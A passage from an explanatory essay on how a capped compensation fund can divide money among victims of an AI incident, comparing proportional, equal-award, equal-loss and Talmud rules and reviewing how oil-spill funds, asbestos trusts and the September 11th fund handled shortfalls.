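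The proportional rule also allows a simpler method. If every loss is at its ceiling, the total is 300 and the fund covers 30 percent. The final percentage can't be lower than that, so the administrator can pay 30 percent of every dollar that claimants have proved. Paying 30 percent of the floors gives the claimants 6, 12 and 18, or 36 in total instead of 48.4. With thousands of claimants, the two methods would give nearly the same payments, because one claimant's loss would hardly affect the total.

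The safe percentage rises as the evidence improves. If accountants establish that C lost at most 110, the ceilings add up to 250 and the administrator can raise the payment to 36 percent. The trust repaying customers of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, has similarly released money from a reserve for disputed claims. A court allowed the trust to cut the reserve by $1.9 billion, according to The Block's *FTX to start next creditor payout on Sep. 30* (2025). Sullivan (2026), in *FTX Trust Cleared For $600M Disputed Claim Fund Reduction*, reports a further cut after the trust had processed thousands of claims.

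### Closing some accounts early

Under CEA, the administrator can sometimes make a final payment to one claimant while other claimants' losses are still unknown. With a fund of 90 and three claimants, anyone with a proven loss of 30 or less will be compensated in full, whatever the others lost. This could be very useful for a fund with thousands of small claims. Under the proportional rule, the administrator can't finalize any award until the total losses are known.

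Dietzenbacher, Tamura and Thomson (2023), in *Partial-implementation invariance and claims problems*, study a version of consistency for accounts that close early. They set the departing claimants' claims to zero, subtract those claimants' awards from the fund and apply the rule again. The proportional rule, CEA, CEL and the Talmud rule also satisfy this version.

Under the random-arrival rule, paying one claimant and then recalculating the other awards can change them. If the Talmud's three widows share an estate of 200, paying the second widow her award and closing her account raises the first widow's award from 33⅓ to 50 at the third widow's expense. A fund that used random arrival would therefore have to fix everyone's awards at the start and not recalculate them.

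### When the safe payment is too small

A claimant whose loss could be zero has a safe payment of zero. Such claimants include a firm that closed after the incident but might have failed anyway, and people whose stolen data criminals haven't used yet. Some of them may need help most urgently.

*Public Law 89-645* (1966), an American nuclear law, lets the government and insurers pay for immediate assistance after a nuclear incident, before the damages are known and without asking victims to give up their claims. The payments count towards any final settlement. They could still turn out to be too high, so a fund that copied this rule would need to limit them and treat possible overpayments as a cost of emergency relief.

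The current nuclear liability statute also has a cruder limit on early payments. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the legal cap on liability, total payments can't exceed 15 percent of the cap without the court's approval. The court can approve more under a distribution plan, or if the payments are unlikely to interfere with a later plan.

Fifteen percent of a fund of 90 is 13.5, well below the safe total under every rule in the table. But a limit on the total doesn't make each payment safe. Under CEL, all 13.5 would have to go to C, because A and B might end up with nothing.

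### Claimants who haven't come forward

The possibility of later claims reduces how much can safely be paid now. Suppose investigators think that victims who haven't come forward yet lost at most 60 in total. The administrator adds this 60 to the total of everyone else's ceilings and repeats the calculation. Under the proportional rule, A's safe payment from the fund of 90 falls from 6.4 (20/280 of the fund) to 5.3 (20/340).

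The number of later claimants can matter as much as the size of their losses. The table gives the total that A, B and C can safely receive from the fund of 90.

| Rule | No later claimants | One with a loss of 60 | Sixty with losses of 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | 80 | 65 | 30 |
| Talmud | 60 | 53.3 | 50 |
| Proportional | 48.4 | 38.1 | 38.1 |
| CEL | 23.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 |

CEA's safe payments go from the largest to the second smallest. CEA pays the sixty small claims in full, which uses 60 and leaves only 30 for A, B and C. Under CEL, the small claimants would get nothing and wouldn't affect the others' payments. The proportional rule gives the same result in both cases because it depends only on the total. An administrator who chooses CEA to pay quickly therefore needs a reliable count of the victims, which may be hard to get if a faulty AI system had millions of users.

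If there is no limit on later claims, no payment is completely safe under the proportional rule. The fund could set a filing deadline, but this would exclude people who couldn't have discovered their losses in time. It could instead reserve a fixed amount for late claims. With 20 set aside, the known claimants would share 70, and the administrator could safely pay 23 percent of proven losses. The late claimants would then recover all their losses if those losses totaled 20, but only a fifth if they totaled 100, so victims with identical losses could receive very different awards depending on when they came forward.

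The nuclear statute requires any distribution plan to set money aside for injuries that people may not discover until later, but leaves the amount to the court. A court could base the amount on a forecast, for example by reserving enough to have a 95 percent chance of covering late claims. This would allow larger early payments but might still leave too little for late claims. The Manville trust paid 10 percent of each claim for several years, then cut this to 5 percent when more people filed claims, according to Lederer's (2005) testimony to the US Senate.

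### Paying in instalments

A fund may also receive its money in stages. A division rule satisfies composition up if dividing each new sum among the unpaid parts of the claims gives the same result as dividing all the money at once. The table shows whether this holds for known claims of 30, 70 and 110 when a fund receives 90 first and 60 later.

| Rule | After the first 90 | After another 60 | Dividing 150 at once |
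|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 12.9, 30, 47.1 | 21.4, 50, 78.6 | 21.4, 50, 78.6 |
| CEA | 30, 30, 30 | 30, 60, 60 | 30, 60, 60 |
| CEL | 0, 25, 65 | 10, 50, 90 | 10, 50, 90 |
| Talmud | 15, 35, 40 | 22.5, 52.5, 75 | 15, 47.5, 87.5 |

The first three rules pass because a later payment can continue from where the earlier one stopped. Under CEL, for example, the first payment leaves A with 30 unpaid and B and C with 45 each. The next 60 reduces all three unpaid amounts to 20, the same result as paying the whole 150 at once.

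The Talmud rule fails because it switches methods at half of the claims, and the first payment reduces the claims from which that half is calculated. Under the original claims, C alone would receive the next 35, because A and B already have half of what they claimed. Treating the unpaid amounts as new claims gives A and B a share of that money, and C ends up with 12.5 less than a single payment would have given it.

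Composition down is the matching requirement for a fund that shrinks, and the same three rules satisfy it. But meeting this requirement doesn't protect early payments. If the fund shrinks from 150 to 90, A's award under CEL falls from 10 to zero, and A has to return anything it has already received. When the size of the fund is in doubt, the administrator should calculate safe payments from the smallest amount the fund might hold. If that amount were 60 instead of 90, the safe total under the proportional rule would fall from 48.4 to 32.3.

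In 2006 Christopher Chambers conjectured that the proportional rule, CEA and CEL were the only consistent rules that treat equal claims equally and satisfy both composition properties. Schlegel used proof ideas generated by AI models to show that the whole family of rules with the parameter θ also meets these conditions. With θ at −0.02, the first 90 is divided into about 17, 32 and 41. Another 60 brings the totals to about 25, 52 and 73, the same as dividing 150 at once. A fund can therefore choose a compromise between proportional and equal awards without its payment schedule affecting the final amounts.

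Schlegel also considers rules that treat some claimants differently. A fund can pay one group in full before another, such as injury claimants before everyone else, and still pass both tests, as long as it uses a suitable rule within each group. But the compromise that gives injuries priority for half the fund fails. If C's claim is for injuries, C gets 94.4 when the fund divides 150 at once and 98.5 when it divides 90 and then 60.

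If a rule has either composition property, no award falls as the fund grows. The same is true of the Talmud rule, although it has neither property. Under any of these rules, awards can therefore be recalculated from the original claims each time money is added, and no victim will have to return money already paid.

The composition properties assume that the claims don't change between payments. If assessors are still revising the claims, passing both tests isn't enough, and the administrator should keep early payments at the safe level.

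### When shortfalls repeat

An annual cap could leave the same businesses short after each of several incidents. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues propose adding each claimant's past unpaid losses to their current claim, then applying an ordinary division rule to the totals. No one can receive more than their current claim, so the method shares any excess equally among the other claimants, up to their own current claims.

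Suppose two firms each lose 50 this year and the fund holds 60. The proportional rule would give each firm 30. If the first firm still has 50 unpaid from last year, its adjusted claim is 100 and the awards become 40 and 20. This makes up for some of the first firm's unpaid losses from last year, but the second firm could reasonably object to receiving 10 less because of a shortfall it didn't cause.

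Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that meets two conditions. If two claimants both receive less than their current claims, the final adjustment must change their awards by the same amount. If the adjustment brings someone up to their full claim, that person's increase can't be larger than the increase for those who still receive less than their claims.

The method still guarantees that no award falls when the fund grows, but it can lose both composition properties. In one of the paper's examples, which uses CEL, three claimants receive 9, 4 and 2 from a fund of 15. If the fund pays 5 first and 10 later, they receive 8, 5 and 2 in total. The administrator shouldn't use this method for instalments on a single set of claims, because it would count the unpaid amounts twice.

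A new claimant can increase someone else's award. In another example, two claimants have current claims of 2 and 15, earlier shortfalls of 1 and 20, and a fund of 15. The proportional version gives them about 1.2 and 13.8. A third claimant then arrives with a current claim of 1 and an earlier shortfall of 100. The large shortfall gives the newcomer a tentative award of almost 11, but they can keep only 1. After the others share the excess, the awards are 2, 12 and 1, so the first claimant's award rises from about 1.2 to 2.

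This makes safe payments harder to calculate. The first claimant's worst case is no longer the one with the most later claimants. An administrator who assumed it was and paid 2 might have to ask for some of it back if the third claimant never appeared.

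## Which rules tempt claimants to exaggerate?

Under any rule that satisfies claims monotonicity, a larger claim never lowers an award and may raise it. This seems fair if the claim matches the loss. But the administrator sees only the claim, so a claimant who exaggerates can get the same award as one who really lost more.

How much a claimant gains by exaggerating depends on the rule and on which claimant does it. Suppose the fund holds $150 million and A, B and C really lost $30 million, $70 million and $110 million. The table shows how much each claimant's award rises if they add a dollar to their claim.

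| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 61 cents | 48 cents | 34 cents |
| CEA | 1 dollar | 0 | 0 |
| CEL | 67 cents | 67 cents | 67 cents |
| Talmud | 50 cents | 50 cents | 50 cents |

Under constrained equal awards (CEA), only A can gain by exaggerating. Its award rises dollar for dollar with its claim until the claim reaches 50. B and C already receive the largest award the rule gives anyone, so claiming more would not get them more.

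### If claims cost nothing

Suppose the fund accepts any claim up to 150 without checking it. Under the proportional rule, A could raise its award from 21.4 to 68.2 by claiming 150 instead of the 30 it lost. B and C would then claim 150 too, and each claimant would receive 50. That is 20 more than A lost and less than half of what C lost.

Ashlagi, Karagözoğlu and Klaus (2012), in *A non-cooperative support for equal division in estate division problems*, prove that this also happens under other rules that pay out the whole fund, treat equal claims equally and never pay a larger claim less than a smaller one. Under these rules, every equilibrium (a set of claims that no claimant can profitably change on their own) gives all claimants equal shares. Under the proportional rule everyone claims the whole fund, while under CEA a claim of 50 is enough. If nobody checked the claims, choosing between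 the proportional rule and constrained equal losses (CEL) would make no difference to the payouts.

If the rule has to satisfy only claims monotonicity instead of the condition about larger and smaller claims, Ashlagi and colleagues still get equal shares with up to three claimants. With four or more, they also require that nobody can change other people's awards without changing their own.

Exaggeration can also shrink the fund, for instance if the administrator pays investigators and lawyers out of it. *(In)efficiency and equitability of equilibrium outcomes in a family of bargaining games* (Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam, 2022) studies a game in which each dollar of excess claims destroys a fixed amount of the fund. Suppose that amount is one dollar, the fund holds 100, and three people claim 20, 30 and 50. If the first raises their claim to 30, the fund shrinks to 90, but under the proportional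 rule their award still rises from 20 to 24.5. The other two together lose about 14.5.

With enough players, every equilibrium under the proportional rule wastes money, and the waste approaches the whole fund as their number grows. Under CEA, everyone claims an equal share and nothing is wasted. I don't think this is much of an argument for CEA in a compensation fund, because the players in the game have no losses to recover, so equal shares are a more natural outcome for them than for A and C, who do.

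### When victims pay for proof

Most funds do ask for evidence. In *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents*, published in November 2026, Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne include its cost. A claimant pays a fixed amount to support each dollar of true loss, mainly for lawyers and documents. Each false dollar costs at least as much, because the claimant also risks a penalty. If p is the cost per true dollar and q the cost per false dollar, a claimant ends up with

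award − p × (true part of the claim) − q × (false part of the claim).

A rule is truthful at these costs if claiming the exact loss is always at least as good as any other claim. The marginal gain is the extra award from claiming one more dollar. A victim does better by leaving out part of a real loss if the marginal gain is below p, and by exaggerating if it is above q. The rule is therefore truthful exactly when its marginal gain is never below p or above q for any possible set of claims.

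| Rule | Smallest gain | Largest gain | With three claimants, truthful if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 0 | 1 | p = 0 and q ≥ 1 |
| CEA | 0 | 1 | p = 0 and q ≥ 1 |
| CEL, three or more claimants | 0 | 1 − 1/N | p = 0 and q ≥ 2/3 |
| Contested garment, two claimants | 1/2 | 1/2 | Not applicable |
| TAL-1/N | 1/N | 1 − 1/N | p ≤ 1/3 and q ≥ 2/3 |

TAL-1/N, where N is the number of claimants, is the member of the TAL-family that switches methods at 1/N of total claims. For two claimants, it is the contested garment rule, which is truthful if p is at most 50 cents and q is at least 50 cents.

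The first three rules fail if honest proof costs anything. Under the proportional rule, the gain per extra dollar claimed is (E/T) × (T − c)/T, where E is the fund, T the total of all claims and c the claimant's own claim. This is close to zero when one claimant accounts for nearly all the claims, and close to one when the claim is a small share of the total and the fund nearly covers all claims. Under constrained equal awards (CEA), a claimant gains nothing by claiming more than the common award. Under constrained equal losses (CEL), the smallest claimants may get nothing however carefully they prove their losses.

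Suppose honest proof costs 30 cents per dollar, a false claim costs 70 cents, and the fund holds 150. TAL-1/3 is truthful at these costs, but the proportional rule can fail in either direction.

- If the losses are 30, 70 and 150, the last dollar of C's claim adds only 24 cents to its award. C does best by claiming about 124 and giving up on the rest.
- If the losses are 20, 40 and 100, an extra dollar adds 82 cents to A's award. A does best by inflating its claim from 20 to about 33.

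No rule works over a wider range of costs than TAL-1/N, and the case of three claimants shows why. If each claims the whole 150, they receive 50 each on average, or 33 cents per dollar claimed, so the smallest gain per dollar can't be higher than 33 cents. If each claims 75, they again receive 50 on average, or 67 cents per dollar claimed, so the largest gain per dollar can't be lower than 67 cents.

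### How useful is TAL-1/N?

The range shrinks quickly as the number of claimants grows. With a thousand claimants, TAL-1/N guarantees honesty only if true claims cost at most a tenth of a cent per dollar to prove and false ones cost at least 99.9 cents. The rule would also be almost the same as CEL, so a firm that lost $100,000 could receive as little as $100 in a severe shortage.

The proportional rule does better in a large fund than the theorem suggests. If every claim is a tiny part of the total, claiming another dollar earns almost exactly the percentage that the fund pays. Claims on a fund that pays 40 percent should therefore be honest if proving a real loss costs less than 40 cents per dollar claimed and supporting a false one costs more. Claimants may not know the percentage when they file, but if it could be anywhere from 30 to 70, proving a real loss is still worthwhile at up to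 30 cents per dollar. The theorem is stricter because it requires honesty for every possible set of claims, including those in which one claimant dominates.

CEA's failure is partly a technicality too. If A, B and C lost 30, 70 and 110, B might prove only 60 to save money, but all three awards would stay the same. The real problem is that claimants whose losses are below the common award can gain by exaggerating.

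A truthful rule may still be expensive. In the first case above, the three victims would spend 75, half the fund, on proving losses of 250. Under TAL-1/3, A would pay 9 to obtain an award of 10. A court that demands stricter evidence to deter fraud will often raise the cost of honest claims too. The paper proves that no truthful rule has a lower total cost of honest proof than TAL-1/N, but that cost may still not be very low.

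The model also has three assumptions that may not hold after an AI incident:

- Costs rise in proportion to the claim. In practice an expert's report may cost the same for a small firm as for a large one, and some lawyers charge a share of the award instead of the claim.
- Claimants know exactly what they lost. B, whose loss could be anywhere from 40 to 100, might claim 100 in good faith, and it would be hard to punish B for that.
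- Nobody claims more than the whole fund. C's claim of 110 on a fund of 90 is outside the model.

The model also covers only cases in which true losses exceed the fund. If losses total 120 and the fund holds 150, every rule pays claims in full until overstatements use up the spare 30, so switching rules does not discourage people from exaggerating.

### When the fund pays for audits

The choice of rule can change if the fund pays to check claims. Ertemel (2026), in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards*, considers claimants who all have the same documented loss. Some also have a further loss, but only the claimants themselves know whether they do. The fund can cover all the documented losses but not every possible further loss. It audits some of the larger claims and fines anyone it catches lying.

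Suppose ten firms each have a documented loss of $1 million and might have lost $2 million more. The fund holds $16 million. Six firms claim $3 million each, and the other four claim $1 million each. Under constrained equal awards (CEA), the six receive $2 million each and the four receive $1 million each, so a firm that lost only $1 million gains $1 million by claiming $3 million. Under the proportional rule, the six receive about $2.18 million each. If one of them lost only $1 million, it would have received $0.8 million by claiming that amount, so it gains about $1.38 million by exaggerating.

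To deter a lie, the probability of an audit must be at least

gain from lying / (gain from lying + fine).

With a fine of $1 million, that is 50 percent under CEA and about 58 percent under the proportional rule. The fund would need 3 audits on average under CEA and at least 3.5 under the proportional rule. Ertemel proves that, in this model, CEA is the only rule that always needs the fewest audits among rules that pay out as much as the claims allow, treat equal claims equally and never pay more than a claim.

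This doesn't contradict the result about costly proof, because honest claimants pay nothing here. CEA looks good when the fund checks claims, but worse when victims have to pay for their own evidence.

Keeping audits to a minimum also requires the administrator to choose at random between auditing all the larger claims and auditing none of them. If it chose each claim for audit independently, catching one liar would free money for another who escaped, so lying could still be profitable. A public fund would have trouble justifying this all-or-none choice, so it would probably need more audits than the minimum. The audits must also be perfectly accurate, which is hard to achieve when the disputed loss is future business.

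### Splitting and merging claims

Claimants can also manipulate an award without lying about their total losses. A company might file separately for each subsidiary, or several victims might combine their claims. The table again uses losses of 30, 70 and 110.

| Rule and fund | Change | Combined award before | Combined award after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA, 150 | C splits into two claims of 55 | 60 | 80 |
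| CEL, 150 | A and B merge | 60 | 70 |
| Talmud, 150 | A and B merge | 62.5 | 70 |
| Talmud, 90 | C splits into two claims of 55 | 40 | 50 |
| Proportional, either fund | Any split or merger | No change | No change |

CEA rewards splitting because each new claimant gets another equal award. CEL rewards merging because the merged claimant bears one equal loss instead of two. Thomson notes that CEA resists merging and CEL resists splitting. The Talmud rule can reward either, depending on the size of the fund. More generally, a rule in the TAL-family resists merging when the fund covers less than the fraction θ of total claims and resists splitting when it covers more.

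Only the proportional rule always resists both. As with range claims, this is because if one can cut every claim into equal small pieces without changing the total, the fund must pay every claimed dollar at the same rate.

Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022) show in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* that the proportional rule is still the only one that resists both merging and splitting when only identical claimants may merge and a claim may split only into identical parts. This holds if claims are positive rational numbers, or if the rule also satisfies claims monotonicity or continuity.

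Splitting claims is a practical concern for a fund that pays everyone a fixed baseline before dividing the rest proportionally. With a fund of 150 and a baseline of 20, C can raise its total from 74 to 77.7 by splitting in two, because it collects the baseline twice. An administrator could count companies with the same owner as one claimant, which should stop most splitting. Combining claims may be harder to police, since victims often have good reasons to share a lawyer.

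### Inflating a range

When claims are ranges, a claimant can try to raise the ceiling of its range. Suppose B persuades an assessor to raise its ceiling from 100 to 200, while its floor stays at 40. The fund holds 150, and the other ranges are still 20 to 40 for A and 60 to 160 for C.

| Method | B's award with a ceiling of 100 | B's award with a ceiling of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoints, Talmud rule | 47.5 | 72.5 |
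| Midpoints, proportional rule | 50 | 69.2 |
| Floors first, residual in proportion to widths | 50 | 57.1 |
| Floors first, residual by the Talmud rule | 50 | 50 |

If the administrator pays the floors and divides the remaining 30 in proportion to the widths of the claimants' ranges, B's share of that 30 rises from 10 to 17.1. Under the Talmud version, each claimant still gets 10.

This is only one case, and the Talmud version can reward inflation when the residual is larger. With a fund of 200, the residual is 80, and the Talmud version gives 10 to A, 30 to B and 40 to C. A's range is 20 wide, and its share can't exceed half that width. If A raises its ceiling from 40 to 60, the width doubles to 40 and A's share rises to 20, entirely at C's expense. Dividing the residual in proportion to the widths would reward the same exaggeration less, raising A's share from 8.9 to 16.

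Claimants can gain by raising their floor even when raising their ceiling would not help them. If B's floor rises from 40 to 50 and the fund is 150, B's total award under the Talmud version rises from 50 to 56.7. An administrator who pays floors first should therefore check floors more carefully than ceilings. Floors usually depend on invoices and payroll records, which are much easier to check than forecasts of lost business.

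### Who has the evidence after an AI incident?

If an AI agent corrupts a small firm's accounts, the firm may be able to show that the figures are wrong, but not that the agent changed them. The bookkeeping service may have the logs of what the agent did, and the developer may have records of which model was running and how it behaved elsewhere. In the Medicare breach, for example, the finding about patient records came from OpenAI's own review.

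Proving a loss honestly can cost a small victim more than the fund would pay. Suppose a firm lost $100,000 and would have to pay an expert $30,000 to reconstruct what happened. If the fund pays 25 percent, the firm would receive only $25,000, so it wouldn't file. A large company with its own logs and security staff might prove the same loss for very little. The fund would then favour large companies even under a rule that treats equal claims equally.

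The administrator could obtain the logs once and use them for every claim, which would be much cheaper. A list of the entries that the agent altered could confirm thousands of honest claims and expose firms whose accounts it never touched. Stricter evidence rules usually make both honest and false claims more expensive, but shared logs could make honest claims cheaper and false ones riskier. The administrator could also settle technical questions that affect everyone, such as whether the agent could have altered payroll records, so that a thousand firms don't each have to hire an expert.

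The companies with the logs may not want to share them. If the developer keeps whatever the fund doesn't pay out, it saves money when a victim can't prove a loss. Once claims clearly exceed the cap, the developer pays the same total whichever claims succeed, but it may still worry that the logs will help regulators or support other lawsuits. False claims then take money only from other victims, who probably lack the information to challenge them. A fund's rules should therefore require companies to preserve relevant records and hand them over soon after an incident, before routine deletion. The administrator would also have to protect any customer data in the logs.

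An administrator can use logs to check which accounts an agent changed, but not how many customers a firm later lost as a result. The firm has most of the evidence of those losses, so the administrator may have to compare the firm's sales with those of similar firms that the incident didn't affect.

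## What have existing compensation funds done when money ran short?

Most funds that have run short have paid the same percentage of every claim, at least within each class of claimants. Officials usually had to start paying before they knew the claims total, so they often began with a low percentage and changed it later.

| Fund | Money available | Claims | Share of each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
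| *Hebei Spirit* oil spill | 321.6 billion won | 4,227 billion won, of which courts accepted 432.9 billion | 35 percent, then 50, 60 and finally about 74 |
| *Prestige* oil spill | €171.5 million | €885 million in pollution damage | 15 percent at first, 15.22 in the list for the court |
| Manville asbestos trust | The trust's assets | Unknown, because people are still falling ill | 100 percent, then 10, 5 and, by 2013, 7.5 |
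| Celotex asbestos trust | The trust's assets | Unknown, for the same reason | 6.5 percent, then 7.7 from 2015 |
| September 11th fund | $7.375 billion until 2019, no cap since | $17.5 billion awarded by March 2026 | 100 percent, then 50 or 30, then 100 again |

### Oil spills

The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds) compensate victims of tanker spills with money from companies that receive oil by sea. IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) contains the main treaty, the 1992 Fund Convention. The treaty normally limits compensation for one spill, including whatever the shipowner's insurer pays, to 203 million Special Drawing Rights, a unit based on several currencies, or roughly $280 million. If established claims exceed the limit, every claimant receives the same proportion of their claim, whether a fisher, a hotel or a government.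 *Supplementary Fund Liability*, a schedule of British law, applies the same rule to a further fund that some countries have joined.

A claim counts as established once the fund accepts it or a court rules on it, which can take many years. In the meantime, a committee of member states sets a "level of payments", the percentage of each established loss that the fund will pay for now.

After the *Hebei Spirit* spilled oil off South Korea in 2007, victims filed 127,483 claims. IOPC Funds (2019) reports that the courts rejected more than half of them and awarded about a tenth of the total amount claimed. The compensation limit would have covered less than 8 percent of the original claims but covered 74 percent of the final awards.

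Nobody knew this in June 2008, when the committee set the level at 35 percent, where it stayed for seven years. IOPC Funds (2016) explains how the fund's director arrived at a later increase. By March 2016, 93 percent of the claims had been resolved, and the total for these was 388 billion won. If all the remaining claims succeeded in full, the overall total would be 746 billion won and the fund could pay 43 percent. If they received only what a lower court had already awarded, the total would be 447 billion won and the fund could pay 72 percent. The director thought the second outcome much more likely, subtracted a safety margin of 12 percentage points and recommended 60 percent.

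The fund could not have paid more than 43 percent and still been safe in the worst case. The director was willing to go higher partly because the South Korean government had already paid claimants 100 percent of their assessed losses and taken over their claims, so only the government would gain or lose from a change in the level of payments. Korean victims didn't have to wait for the fund, and the government bore the final shortfall of about 111 billion won.

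Even the shipowner's share of the money was uncertain. The ship's insurer converted its limit into won at the exchange rate of November 2008, during the financial crisis, and paid out 186.8 billion won. Ten years later a court used a different rate and set the insurer's share at 139.4 billion won. The overall limit in won had been set in March 2008, so the mistake only changed how the insurer and the fund split the payments. If the overall limit had also fallen, the fund might already have paid out more money than it had.

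The shortage was much worse after the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002. According to IOPC Funds (2019), Spain's Supreme Court eventually awarded €1,439 million, but €554 million of this was for moral and purely environmental damage, which the fund does not cover. The fund gave the court a list of payments at 15.22 percent of the awards it covered. Dividing the limit by the remaining €885 million of pollution damage gives a higher figure, 19 percent, but the detailed calculation is left to another document.

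The final percentage was almost the same as the first. In 2003 the Spanish government claimed €383.7 million. The director provisionally valued this claim at €107 million and paid 15 percent of that amount (IOPC Funds 2005). At the time, the director estimated the total admissible damage in Spain at €303 million or more. The court later awarded the Spanish state alone €803 million for pollution damage, so a payment percentage based on the early estimate would have been far too high.

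Governments also made larger early payments possible after the *Prestige* oil spill. IOPC Funds (2016) reports two payments to Spain totalling about €114 million. In return, Spain had to provide a bank guarantee and promise to pay all the claimants in the country. The French government agreed to "stand last in the queue", and the fund paid individual claimants in France 30 percent of their assessed losses, twice the normal rate. This had cost about €3 million extra by 2016. The French state's share could easily cover that, because its own award of €67.5 million was worth about €10 million at 15.22 percent.

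The fund kept back €800,000 for cases still before French courts and €4,800 for Portugal. Twenty-three years after the *Prestige* sank, the fund was still trying to recover money from the organisation that had inspected the ship (IOPC Funds, 2025).

A fund may start by paying a low percentage of each claim and still have enough to pay in full later. After the *Erika* spill off France in 1999, the fund raised payments from 60 to 80 percent once VAT records showed more clearly what small tourism businesses had lost, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *More Erika payments*. IOPC Funds then kept the level at 80 percent because total claims were still uncertain (*Decision ID*, 2003). Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims* later reports full payment, so the caution delayed part of the victims' money but didn't reduce it.

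Officials defend this caution as a way to treat claimants equally. In IOPC Funds' *Decision ID* (1993), the committee limited payments to between 30 and 40 percent for this reason, and the director chose to pay only 25 percent for the time being.

Many victims don't have tax records like those of French hotels. IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes how fisheries experts studied the effects of the 2024 *Terranova* spill in the Philippines, including changes in the market for fish. The fund used the results to start assessing more than 41,000 claims, which is much cheaper than reconstructing each fisher's income. After a spill in Singapore the same year, the fund paid an insurer a provisional $11 million for clean-up costs and later approved more than $16 million, so the first payment did not overpay the insurer.

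The IOPC Funds had 15 open incidents at the end of 2025 and had paid £823 million in compensation since 1978. The supplementary fund raises the total available to about $1 billion in the 34 countries that belong to it, but no spill has needed it so far. A higher limit is an effective way to address shortfalls, but it came too late for the *Prestige* spill, which had a limit even lower than today's 203 million.

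### Asbestos trusts

American asbestos trusts, set up by bankrupt manufacturers, have to share their money with people who aren't ill yet, because asbestos diseases can appear decades after exposure. The Manville trust first paid claims in full in the order it settled them, and it ran short of cash within about two years. In 1994 it began paying only a percentage of each claim's value. Its chair, Robert Falise, told the Los Angeles Times that this was "unfortunately necessary" but would at least allow the trust to pay people, and he hoped to raise the percentage once the trust had more information about future claims.

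The settlement in *In Re Joint E. & S. Dist. Asbestos Litigation* (1995), a federal case in New York, combined pro rata payment with a "scheduled value" for each disease. In 1994 Congress added a requirement to section 524(g) of the Bankruptcy Code that there be reasonable assurance that an asbestos trust can pay present claims and similar future ones in substantially the same way. The law mentions pro rata payments and regular reviews of the estimates as ways to achieve this.

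A scheduled value is a standard price for an injury. The Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Scheduled Values for the Celotex Asbestos Trust* explains that the trust based its values on what similar claims were worth in court and what the companies had paid before bankruptcy. Victims can also ask for an individual review, which compares their case with others involving the same disease. The trust then pays a percentage of the result.

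This works much like an ex ante rule, with averages taken from past settlements. The trust doesn't have to work out exactly what each person lost, so more of its money can go to victims. But two people with the same disease may have very different losses, and the standard value ignores most of the difference. The method also depends on thousands of earlier cases, which a fund for a new kind of accident wouldn't have.

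A table in the records of the Pennsylvania General Assembly (2013) shows what eight trusts paid for mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes.

| Trust | Scheduled value | Percentage | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong World Industries | $110,000 | 20 | $22,000 |
| Burns & Roe | $60,000 | 25 | $15,000 |
| Babcock & Wilcox | $90,000 | 7.5 | $6,750 |
| Fibreboard | $135,000 | 7.6 | $10,260 |
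| Kaiser | $70,000 | 35 | $24,500 |
| Manville | $350,000 | 7.5 | $26,250 |
| Owens Corning | $215,000 | 8.8 | $18,920 |
| USG | $155,000 | 20 | $31,000 |

The percentages are a poor guide to how much each trust paid. Kaiser paid 35 percent of its scheduled value and Manville 7.5 percent, but Manville paid slightly more because its scheduled value was five times as high. Someone with valid claims against all eight trusts would have received $154,680, or 13 percent of the combined scheduled values.

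Trustees revise the percentages as their forecasts change. Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Payment Percentage Adjustment* (2015) announced an increase from 6.5 to 7.7 percent after the trustees considered the number and timing of future claims and how easily they could sell the trust's assets. Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust (2023) announced another adjustment and stated that individually reviewed claims receive the percentage in effect on the day of payment. A pro rata rule therefore treats victims equally over time only if the forecasts are right. If the percentage changes, two people with the same illness can receive different amounts because the trust took longer to process one of their claims.

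The value of a trust's assets can be as hard to predict as the claims against it. California's Fire Victim Trust compensates people for wildfires that the power company PG&E caused, and about half of its original funding was in PG&E shares. The trust first announced what percentage of each approved claim it would pay in March 2021, and had raised that percentage three times by March 2024.

### The September 11th fund

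Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund in 2011, mainly for people who had become ill from the dust and debris of the attacks. By 2019 Congress had provided $7.375 billion and set a filing deadline of December 2020. In February 2019 Rupa Bhattacharyya, the special master who ran the fund, concluded that the money would run out.

Claimants who had filed by 1 February and were still waiting would receive 50 percent of what the fund would previously have awarded, and those who filed later would receive 30 percent. People who had already been paid kept the full amount. Three people with the same cancer and losses could have received 100, 50 and 30 percent of the same award, depending on when they filed and how quickly the fund processed their claims.

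Bhattacharyya acknowledged that this was inequitable and said she had hoped to spare everyone who had already filed. The fund couldn't reasonably ask sick people to return money, so some inequality was unavoidable by then. Using a single percentage for everyone still waiting would have reduced it, but those of them who had filed first would have received less. The fund could have avoided most of the problem by paying everyone less at the start, as the oil funds do, but that would have meant withholding money from seriously ill people because of a forecast.

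The cuts lasted less than six months. In July 2019 Congress removed the cap, extended the deadline to 2090 and told the fund to pay claimants the amounts it had cut. VCF (2026) reports that the fund had awarded $17.5 billion by 31 March 2026, more than twice the old cap. It had received 108,365 claims and made a first decision on 73,652 of them.

The law kept a different kind of limit, which since 2015 has generally capped awards for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering, at $250,000 for cancer and $90,000 for other illnesses. Like constrained equal awards (CEA), this cap reduces the largest claims and leaves smaller ones unchanged, but it applies to only one part of each award.

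### When injury comes first

The Price-Anderson Act, the American nuclear liability law, leaves the division largely to a judge. It limits compensation for a reactor accident to the insurance the industry must provide, now roughly $16 billion. If claims may exceed the limit, the court's distribution plan must allocate appropriate amounts to personal injury, property damage and a reserve for injuries that appear later. The plan can rank claimants and classes of claims if a fair division requires it, but the law doesn't prescribe a formula or put personal injury first. A judge could therefore choose proportional payment, CEA or something else. No American accident has tested this. Insurers paid only about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, including legal costs.

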